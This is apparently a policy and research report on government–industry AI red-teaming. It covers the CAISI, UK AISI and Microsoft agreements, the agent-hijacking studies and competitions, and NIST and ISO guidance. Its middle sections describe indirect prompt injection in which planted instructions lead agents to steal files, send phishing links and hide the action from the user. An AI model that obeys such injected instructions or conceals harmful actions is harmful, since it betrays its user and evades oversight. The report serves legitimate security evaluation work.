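Microsoft doesn't define the frameworks, datasets and workflows it plans to share. A framework would probably list the attacks to try and the harms to look for. A dataset would contain the test cases, such as several thousand malicious emails for an email agent. A workflow might specify which version to test, how many attempts to make, who checks the scores and when to retest. The workflow could improve reproducibility the most, because teams can share test cases and still get different results, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Claude in 2024.

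Shared datasets also carry a risk. If Microsoft helps write the test cases, its developers know the questions in advance, and the cases could end up in a model's training data even if nobody intends it. CAISI could keep part of each dataset private. It already has private benchmarks, which it built with universities and other agencies and used in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Outsiders could not repeat that part of the test, so the partners will have to give up some reproducibility to guard against a model that has learned the answers.

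Microsoft compares adversarial assessment to checking whether a car's airbags, seatbelts and brakes work. The comparison fits the purpose of the testing better than its methods, which are still being developed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains that the US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. CAISI prescribes no standards for AI models, and Microsoft is helping to design the tests while its AI products are already in use.

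There is still a good case for letting a developer help. Microsoft has its own AI red team and expects the joint work to build on that team's research and its tools for detecting "compromised models at scale", presumably meaning models that someone has tampered with. NIST wants CAISI to look for backdoors, a form of hidden malicious behaviour, in adversaries' AI systems, so CAISI might be able to use such tools well beyond Microsoft's products. Officials who write a test method alone might also make it too slow or too artificial for a company to run before every release.

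A company that helps write a test has an interest in making it one that its products pass. Even if the company acts in good faith, its engineers know their own systems best and will naturally think first of the failures they have already seen. Trials by rival developers and independent testers would expose some of the failures they overlook. Microsoft mentions industry and international groups where such trials could take place, but does not commit to submitting the joint method to any of them.

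Of the two public accounts of the arrangement, only NIST's describes classified testing and models without safeguards, and only Microsoft's describes shared datasets and workflows. The table compares the accounts on the seven choices that a testing standard must settle.

| What a standard must fix | NIST, on all three companies | Microsoft, on its US agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The threat assumed | National security risks in general | Cyberattacks, other criminal misuse and unexpected behaviour |
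| The version tested | Models before and after release | "Frontier models", with no version or stage |
| The access given | Often models with reduced or removed safeguards | Not described |
| The attack budget | Not described | Not described |
| The scoring rule | Not described | Possibly part of the shared frameworks |
| The reporting format | Information-sharing, with no stated format | A promise to share lessons as the work progresses |
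| Who acts on the result | The developer, through voluntary improvements | Microsoft, which will apply the lessons to its products |

Neither account mentions an attack budget, and readers cannot interpret a success rate without one. The agreements themselves may be more specific, but other developers and testers cannot yet learn from them.

### The parallel agreement with UK AISI

Microsoft describes its British agreement as a research partnership. The two sides will study how to evaluate high-risk capabilities and judge how well safeguards contain them. They will also study how conversational AI systems interact with users in "sensitive contexts", a topic Microsoft classes as societal resilience.

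This second topic takes the British agreement beyond adversarial testing. For example, a person in distress who asks a chatbot for advice is not attacking it, but the chatbot may still do harm without breaking any of its rules. Testers would learn more about such cases by observing realistic conversations than by trying jailbreaks. The American agreement, as Microsoft describes it, has no equivalent topic.

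The two agreements overlap on safeguards, because the obvious way to test a safeguard is to attack it. Both could therefore produce a method for testing safeguards. Microsoft names frameworks, datasets and workflows as products of the American work, but for the British work it names only subjects of research. It does not mention a plan for CAISI and UK AISI to combine their results. Microsoft is a party to both agreements, so it could carry a scoring rule from one to the other. Without such an effort, the institutes could easily end up with two scales again.

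Microsoft also works on evaluation with the International Network and at least two other bodies. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group in which leading developers work on shared evaluation methods, and MLCommons is a nonprofit whose AILuminate benchmarks measure safety and security. In February 2026, Microsoft announced work with institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to extend AILuminate to more languages, cultures and types of media. A company that works with so many groups can help their methods converge. But nobody has said which group's method would take precedence if they conflict, and because NIST has said it wants the US to dominate standards, other countries may be reluctant to adopt a method that CAISI and one American company wrote.

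Microsoft promised to share what it learned as the partnerships progressed, but gave no date or format. On 15 November 2026, NIST's list of AI news had no entry for the May agreements, and none of its entries mentioned Microsoft, Google DeepMind or xAI. The list consists of one-line summaries, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the partners had produced nothing.

### What CAISI stopped publishing

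On 11 May, Reuters found that the link to NIST's announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions.

Citing people familiar with the matter, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they completed an executive order on AI (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, published in Hindustan Times). Administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally and coordinate with other agencies.

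The Journal's sources were anonymous, but later events fit their account. ABC News reported that by August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports. The testing framework that followed the order is also confidential, and CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say whether they took part.

CAISI still published some work after the reported halt. It posted an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. Later, under its new name, it published recommended practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The restriction therefore seems to apply mainly to assessments of American models.

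Treating Chinese models differently is defensible. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that anyone can download, so CAISI needs no agreement with Z.ai and has no confidential access to protect. The AI Action Plan also directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. A report on an unreleased American model, by contrast, could reveal trade secrets or a weakness that the developer has not fixed. The result is still lopsided, because outsiders can examine how CAISI tests models from companies that have signed no agreement, while much of its work under the agreements is not public.

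CAISI's earlier published evaluation of DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

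Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates", but the published figures allow a more cautious reading. A gap of 86 percentage points is too large to dismiss, but well-known attacks are the ones developers are most likely to have trained their models to resist. The American models' 8% may therefore show only how well they resist that technique, and a tester who adapted the attack to each model might find a smaller gap. Readers can raise this objection because NIST disclosed that the technique was common, which they could not do if the test were unpublished, as with a Microsoft model.

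### Directors, money and a new name

Three people led CAISI within a few months in 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took over in April and that the White House removed him after four days. Some officials thought his removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had served in the Department of Energy during Trump's first term, replaced him and was director when CAISI announced the May agreements.

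Fall resigned after three months, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director while continuing to run CAISI's parent institute. In early November, CAISI still had no permanent director.

This turnover is a problem for a project such as a shared dataset, which may take years and depends on someone setting priorities. But the technical staff may matter more than the director from day to day. Transformer's mid-2026 account describes CAISI's experts as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, as the center's head of AI safety.

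CAISI's budget limits how many such people it can hire. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that CAISI had about $15 million available in 2026, because it could also draw on half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

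Comparisons with Britain vary for much the same reason. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of CAISI. Eight times CAISI's $10 million allocation is $80 million, and six times the $15 million it has with the loan is $90 million, so the two funding estimates nearly agree.

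Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July that CAISI would benefit from more resources. He pointed out that people who can test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thinks the need is closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that sum but withdrew it, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

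Funding also affects who writes the method. CAISI must test models from five developers, assess foreign systems and work on standards, all on a budget that has not grown. Microsoft can assign more engineers to a joint dataset than CAISI can, so it may do most of the drafting even if both sides want an equal partnership. With more money, CAISI could build its own version of a test and check Microsoft's against it.

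Some evidence suggests that CAISI's tests have had less effect than UK AISI's. Transformer found that the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. However, developers may leave out findings that are classified or that the government asked them to keep private. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, although it seems to have tested the technology days earlier. No law requires officials or companies to act on CAISI's results.

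The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, suggests a larger change than the evidence supports. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but President Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and federal agencies have adopted it. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last modified on 30 September 2026 and still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under that name.

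DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the department ordered its staff in October to use the new wording in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The order did not apply to legal language or historical records. CAISI's listed tasks likewise concern the AI systems that companies sell today.

### Reporting to the White House

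In October 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

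On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press (AP) report that described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said that the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions. The two accounts differ on the arrangement's form, but in both, CAISI's senior staff answer to the White House as well as, or instead of, the Commerce Department.

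White House involvement may have begun earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would be around April. If so, they may already have been helping to run the centre when NIST announced the May agreements and when the announcement disappeared.

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House will politicise decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that it could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Events in 2026 partly support these fears. The White House removed a director within days, and Cairncross was among the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. But the Wall Street Journal described Cairncross as wanting model evaluations to give more weight to security, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that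 overzealous testing could slow deployment. Cairncross's influence could therefore lead to stricter tests with unpublished results.

Other observers expect the change to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, which is also plausible. In the summer, powerful officials largely left the centre out of decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6. Staff who work beside those officials would have a better chance of being heard before a release, and Kratsios has already supported a larger budget.

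Both predictions could come true, with CAISI gaining influence over individual releases but losing the freedom to publish findings that embarrass the administration or a developer. For the work that Microsoft and NIST have promised to do together, the freedom to publish matters more than the influence. An adviser can persuade a president in a private briefing, but another laboratory can't reproduce a test without the procedure and enough of the data to run it.

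## Shared red-teaming competitions for AI agents

Governments and developers have published more about their joint tests of agent hijacking than about most of their other joint tests. Agent hijacking is a form of indirect prompt injection in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or code file to divert an agent that reads it from its user's task. Agents are vulnerable because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the outside material usually reach the model as a single input, and the model can't reliably tell which parts to obey.

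### The January 2025 study

In January 2025, the US institute, CAISI, published an early study of the problem, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Its staff started from AgentDojo, a public test suite created at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack account and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across data containing a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

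CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the suite and adding more serious malicious tasks. These included running a program from an untrusted address, sending out a user's files in bulk, and emailing a personalised phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. CAISI published the additions, so any laboratory can run the same scenarios. *AgentDojo* in Inspect Evals, UK AISI's public library of tests, credits the US institute with extending the suite.

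The tested agents used Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model in the institutes' first joint report. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then designed new attacks for this model. They developed them on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings without being adapted to them.

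The testers used held-back tasks, so attacks that worked only on the practice cases can't explain the increase. The upgraded Sonnet also resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, so a tester who ran only the published suite would have reported a safer model and missed most of the remaining risk.

CAISI also tried each of five malicious tasks 25 times, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. It recommends looking at each task separately, because an average gives the same weight to sending an innocuous email and stealing a user's five largest files. The theft succeeded less often than average but would do far more damage.

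### Two public competitions

A few specialists can only try so many ideas. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, opens the search to the public through its Arena, a website where people attack AI models for prizes. Its first competition, in autumn 2024, drew 631 participants. UK AISI was the main sponsor of a much larger competition in spring 2025, which *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses. A follow-up in late 2025 dealt only with hijacking, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

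| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks allowed | Direct requests to the agent, and hijacking | Hijacking only |
| Sponsors | UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others | UK AISI and AI developers |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41, with 37 in the main results |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
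| Successes | About 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Success rate by model | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Researchers from Gray Swan and UK AISI wrote the spring paper and built its scenarios by hand. In one scenario, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants tried to obtain another patient's records. The organisers added new goals each week. CAISI had little time to influence the design because Gray Swan announced it as a co-judge on 2 April, four days before the competition ended.

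Developers had a larger role in the follow-up. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and Meta helped build the scenarios. UK AISI and US CAISI commented on the scenarios and scoring. Gray Swan ran the event and wrote the report. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it also contributed to the method of analysis.

There is little sign that Anthropic gained an unfair advantage from its role in the follow-up competition, though that role invites suspicion because attacks succeeded least often against its models in both competitions. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and the participants wrote the attacks. Meta was also involved, and its own entry, SecAlign-70B, did noticeably worse than the Claude and GPT models. Still, having several rivals design a test together is a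 better safeguard than trusting any one of them to act in good faith.

### How the organisers counted successes

In a spring 2025 competition, an automated judge scored each submission first. UK AISI helped calibrate the judge, and its experts reviewed every appeal by hand, according to Gray Swan (2025).

The follow-up used a stricter two-part rule. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the exact harmful action, and a language model then scored the agent's final message to the user from 0 to 10 on several criteria. These always included giving the user no hint of the attack, and the attack succeeded only if the message scored above 7 on every criterion. If an agent sent a private file to a stranger and then mentioned it to the user, the attack would count as a failure.

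This rule lowered the reported rates and widened the gap between the most and least vulnerable models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but concealed it in only about half of those, so its reported rate was 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant, the same calculation gives harmful actions in about 2% of attempts and a reported rate of 0.5%. Gemini was about 17 times as vulnerable as Opus under the official rule, but only about eight times if every harmful action counts.

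The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants in the follow-up could try an attack, read the agent's response and decide whether to submit the attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8%.

In the spring competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. Zou and colleagues also report average success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks, 27.1% for hijacking and 12.7% overall, so these averages must weight the attempts differently. Comparing the 27.1% with the follow-up's 3.2% would wrongly suggest that developers had almost solved hijacking within a year.

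Low success rates per attempt can also hide how much a persistent attacker achieves. In the spring, participants broke every model in every scenario at least once. The top five each had 924 distinct breaks, and with 968 possible pairings of model and scenario, they had probably broken nearly everything available to them. In the follow-up, at least one attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of attempts against it succeeded.

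### How far attacks carried over between models

After the spring competition, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been part of it. With a single attempt per scenario, the attacks got models to break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and within ten attempts the rate approached 100% for most models. Attacks that worked on one model also tended to work on others from the same developer. One reusable attack worked in 58% of scenarios on a Google model and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

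Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the follow-up on all 13 models and two others. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. This pattern is plausible because an attack that beats a well-defended model probably exploits a more basic weakness. However, only 44 of the attacks had beaten Opus. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models.

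Given this pattern, a testing institute could save effort by developing attacks on the most resistant model it can get and then trying them on the rest. But it couldn't safely clear a strong model just because attacks developed on weaker ones had failed. The results also suggest that a single attack could affect several companies' products at once, which a developer testing only its own model would not discover.

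The researchers also found that many attacks failed when rerun on the same model they had originally beaten. The competition had scored each attack only once per model, so small differences between models may be partly due to chance.

### What a competition offers a standard

A competition can put several developers' products through the same test, so their results can be compared. Developers' own reports rarely allow this. In mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of agent use, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. Meta used the AgentDojo benchmark. The late 2025 competition, by contrast, tested models from nine developers on the same scenarios with one scoring rule.

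Conditions differed between models. The organisers turned off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, for most models but left it on for three. Three models couldn't process images, so participants could attack them in only 29 scenarios. In the spring, OpenAI's o3 joined late and received 13,958 attempts, compared with 118,905 for the most heavily attacked model. A written protocol could correct these faults.

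A competition also brings in attackers with different habits and skills. CAISI values this because developers increasingly train their models to resist known attacks, so a fixed list becomes a weaker test. Its own study supports this, since a small team needed only one exercise to find attacks far stronger than those in the public suite.

### Effort, threats and time

The organisers can't control how hard participants try. In the follow-up, the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and they were free to choose their targets. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But that number doesn't measure the attackers' skill or the hours they spent.

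A controlled test can hold attackers' effort constant. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, and costs across the four models differed more than a hundredfold. The test covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks rather than agent hijacking, but a standard for agents could measure cost in the same way.

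The number of successful attacks is also a poor guide to their variety. In Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026), researchers retrained a small model on attacks found by two automated tools. The model trained on 7,132 attacks was later hijacked in up to 47.5% of difficult test cases, compared with up to 27.5% for the one trained on 4,282. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since many of the attacks may have been rewordings of a few. The test had only 40 cases, but repetition is also a concern in the competitions. The follow-up's organisers removed only exact duplicates, so its 8,648 successful attacks represent far fewer separate weaknesses.

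The test conditions were unrealistic in ways that favoured the attackers. Participants in the follow-up could read the agent's conversation up to the point of their attack and knew exactly which harmful action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally protect some of the products. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single injected message.

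That description fits the attackers' access but not their skill. OpenAI later trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it on a copy of the competition. It succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the human figure at 13%. OpenAI was reporting on its own tool, but the gap is so large that it is unsafe to treat any result from human competitors as an upper limit on what attackers can achieve.

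Later competitions may be more realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a three-week challenge against production agents, which include the software that runs the model in a real product. Reflection is co-sponsoring the challenge and has entered its own model, Beam.

Reflection also lists six rounds of the hijacking competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Frequent rounds keep the attacks current, but the organisers planned new scenarios and models for each one, so a lower attack success rate in a later round does not necessarily mean that agents have become safer. Prize money can also change, and larger prizes probably attract more effort. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026, more than seven times the prize pool of late 2025.

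Gray Swan and its partners can get stable comparisons by turning successful attacks into a fixed benchmark. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Anthropic's results from one such benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic competes with the developers of the other two models, and training on similar attacks can raise a model's score on any fixed benchmark. A standard could use the fixed set to track progress and a fresh competition to check that the progress holds against new attacks.

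### What the organisers withheld

After the spring competition, Gray Swan kept seven of the 22 models anonymous at their developers' request. Outsiders can see those models' success rates but can't tell which products the models belong to. Zou and colleagues planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private to prevent developers from tailoring their models to known attacks and criminals from using those attacks. The sponsoring developers received the full set of attacks.

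The follow-up's organisers shared the attacks more selectively. They published the test environments and 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but not on any closed model (one whose developer doesn't release it for download). Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. Other researchers can try their own attacks in the same environments or ask Gray Swan to test a model on the full benchmark, but they can't independently check most of the published success rates.

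This arrangement protects users of products that developers have not yet fixed. It also makes the public dependent on Gray Swan, which has commercial ties to the companies it tests. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* reports that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Forbes also says Gray Swan uses Arena data to train its commercial products, including a filter that blocks attacks. The rules of the spring 2025 competition had promised participants that Gray Swan "doesn't train our defenses on your attacks". Forbes was describing the Arena as a whole, so Gray Swan may treat data from different competitions differently.

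Gray Swan has taken some steps to separate its public measurements from its paid work. In December 2026, it launched a public tracker of AI risks, including hijacking, which it says it funds itself under a published conflict-of-interest policy (Gray Swan, 2026). The government institutes could provide a stronger check on the competitions. They hold the full data from the follow-up, so they could recalculate the success rates and publish the totals without releasing the attacks.

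## From joint practice to written guidance and formal standards

In October 2023, before the US government had signed any testing agreement, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Secretary of Commerce to set guidelines and procedures that would let developers red-team their most powerful models. NIST published a first draft of the guidelines on 26 July 2024, a month before the memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, and they were still in draft in March 2026.

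### Red teaming in the misuse guidance

The second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) covers people who deliberately use a general-purpose model to do harm, for instance by developing a weapon, mounting a cyberattack or producing sexual images of real people.

Under this guidance, a developer first writes threat profiles, before training the model. Each profile sets out who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, how the model could help, and what harm would follow. One capability may need several profiles. A criminal gang and a foreign state, for example, might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways.

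The developer later gives a red team a defined goal and a measure of success, and tests whether the team can get past the safeguards. Testers can't build a real weapon, so they often attempt a stand-in task. NIST wants the stand-in to be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If it were harder, the red team could fail where an attacker would succeed, and the developer would overestimate its safeguards.

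NIST applies similar reasoning to the attack budget. It recommends that developers compare the testers' expertise, time and resources with the attacker's, and make up for any shortfall by giving the testers more access or dividing a complex task into parts. For example, if an attacker could spend a year on an attack but the developer can pay testers for only six weeks, the developer might show the testers how its filters work, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did for the institutes in 2025. NIST also recommends that developers use independent testers and waive any terms of service that forbid the attack.

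This is a sensible way to set up a test, but it does not produce comparable measurements. The red-teaming recommendations don't specify a number of attempts, a common scoring rule or a method for working out how much extra access makes up for ten missing months. NIST advises developers to modify or delay a release if they can't manage the risk, and to leave a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning. Each developer makes both decisions based on its own tolerance for risk.

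NIST calls safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle" and acknowledges that few techniques exist for judging whether they would work in real use.

NIST's recommendations on record-keeping are more concrete. They ask developers to record each exercise's goal, the team's composition and expertise, its resources, access and time, and how far the exercise succeeded. Eight months after this draft appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their joint tests that left out much of this information. The guidance had little visible effect on what the companies told the public, but they may have followed it privately, since NIST lets developers keep such records internal or share them only with selected parties.

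### Who asked for changes

According to ExecutiveGov, the second draft incorporated feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. Some of them published their comments, so readers can compare their requests with that draft.

SIIA, a software trade association with nearly 400 member companies, responded to the first draft in *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). It asked NIST to supply technical guidance where it existed and to label the remaining practices "aspirational". It also objected that the draft treated all powerful models alike.

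SIIA seems to have got part of what it wanted. In a footnote to the second draft, NIST concedes that the science may not yet allow developers to achieve every objective fully, in which case the practices may mainly help them get closer. NIST also says that developers of different sizes may apply the practices differently. But these concessions are general, so developers still have to work out which practices they cover.

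The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The changes NIST listed fit that claim, since they adapted the guidance to open models and put more emphasis on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools. That emphasis helps developers of open models, because a new model that adds little to those already available for download poses little marginal risk.

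Like industry, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, claimed some success. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed several changes that matched the group's earlier feedback, including more detail on timing. Because so many parties were pleased, it is hard to tell whose arguments persuaded NIST.

The think tank IAPS had less success with a request more central to adversarial testing. Its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* urged NIST to define and distinguish the many kinds of test that practitioners call red teaming. The second draft's glossary has a single broad definition, nearly the same as the one in NIST's general glossary. IAPS also recommended realistically simulating persistent, well-resourced attackers, and NIST's advice to match the red team to the attacker's goal partly addresses this.

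Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025. A year later, NIST's web page of such documents, *Guidelines* (2024), still listed it as a second public draft. President Trump had revoked the Biden order five days after the draft came out, which probably made finishing the draft less urgent.

### Guidance on benchmarks, attacks and general testing

In January 2026, NIST published a first draft of AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, an easier subject than adversarial testing. NIST says the draft's practices reflect CAISI's work evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

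Benchmarks are a natural place to start because CAISI can specify most of the procedure in advance, whereas much of the method in an adversarial test is knowledge the tester hasn't written down.

The International Network (NAAIMES, 2026) already refers evaluators of AI agents to the draft AI 800-2, among other texts, for topics its own guidance leaves out. One such topic is how to configure a sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent runs during a test.

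Researchers at Princeton pointed out that NIST concentrates on measuring capability, although NIST notes that many of the practices also suit properties such as robustness. They urged NIST to widen the scope and treat reliability as an objective alongside accuracy. That change would help adversarial testers, because many successful attacks in the hijacking competition of late 2025 failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

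Developers' requests are difficult to find because CAISI does not plan to publish the comments it received on AI 800-2, although people commenting on AI 800-1 could use a public federal docket. Outsiders mostly have to rely on commenters who post their own letters, as the Princeton researchers did. Civil rights groups also posted one, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which praises the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible.

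A related text, AI 800-3, covers the statistics of benchmark results. NIST used scores from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show that a family of statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. These statistical models can account for some questions being harder than others. Red-team results have a similar structure because some requests are harder to jailbreak than others, as UK AISI found with Claude in 2024.

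NIST has also written more general documents. AI 600-1, its profile for generative AI, applies its risk management framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It classifies red teams by their members, who may be ordinary users, experts, a mixture of the two, or people working with AI tools. AI 100-2, which NIST (2026) lists among its security work on AI, names types of attacks and defences. For instance, it distinguishes poisoning a model's training data from planting instructions in material that the model will read later. Teams that use these names can at least tell whether they tried the same kind of attack.

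NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment of almost any AI system. An organisation decides what it wants to learn, then assembles a set of "events" to produce the data. These could presumably include a red-team exercise.

| NIST text | Version | What it offers adversarial testers |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1, generative AI profile | Final, July 2024 | A way to classify red teams |
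| AI 800-1, misuse guidance | Second draft, January 2025 | Advice on setting up and recording an exercise |
| AI 100-2, taxonomy of attacks | 2025 edition | Shared names for attacks |
| AI 800-2, benchmark practices | First draft, January 2026 | Rules for running and reporting fixed tests |
| AI 200-2, general testing framework | First draft, August 2026 | A plan for combining different tests |

### Zero drafts and the ISO procedure

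NIST's guidance is American and voluntary. To turn such a text into an international standard, somebody has to take it through a standards body, and NIST is trying to speed up that process with "zero drafts". NIST describes these as preliminary standards, written with help from interested organisations and made as thorough as possible before they go to the private-sector standards bodies. The committees there can then amend an existing draft instead of writing the first one.

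In May 2026, NIST assigned a zero draft on testing AI systems to a task group in its AI Consortium, which had more than 280 member organisations at its founding. Another group is writing templates for documenting datasets, models and tests, which could eventually give red teams a common reporting format. Any organisation with relevant technical skills can apply to join the consortium, and NIST admits them in order of application. Developers and their critics can therefore both influence a standard before the committee sees it, although large companies can more easily spare the staff.

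CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 with a similar aim for agents. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. Shared rules for identity could help testers, because a test is more informative if everyone agrees on what an agent may do and on whose behalf.

At ISO and IEC, a project usually begins with a proposal from a national member. If enough members vote for it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. Members of the responsible committee then comment and vote. A full international standard also goes to national bodies for a wider enquiry, but a technical specification can skip that step. ISO uses technical specifications when a subject is still developing or members can't yet agree on a full standard.

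The red-teaming project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, is meant to produce a technical specification. A joint working group of the AI and software engineering committees is responsible for it. ISO/IEC registered the project on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, the start of the drafting phase. Sixteen months later, the German standards body still listed it as an approved work item.

The specification will be technology-agnostic, so it should apply to an image classifier as well as a chatbot. Its methods for planning and conducting assessments will follow ISO/IEC 29119, an existing series on software testing. This should encourage the planning stage that Sinha and colleagues found missing from papers on AI red teaming. But guidance this general is unlikely to specify how many times a tester should try to hijack an email agent.

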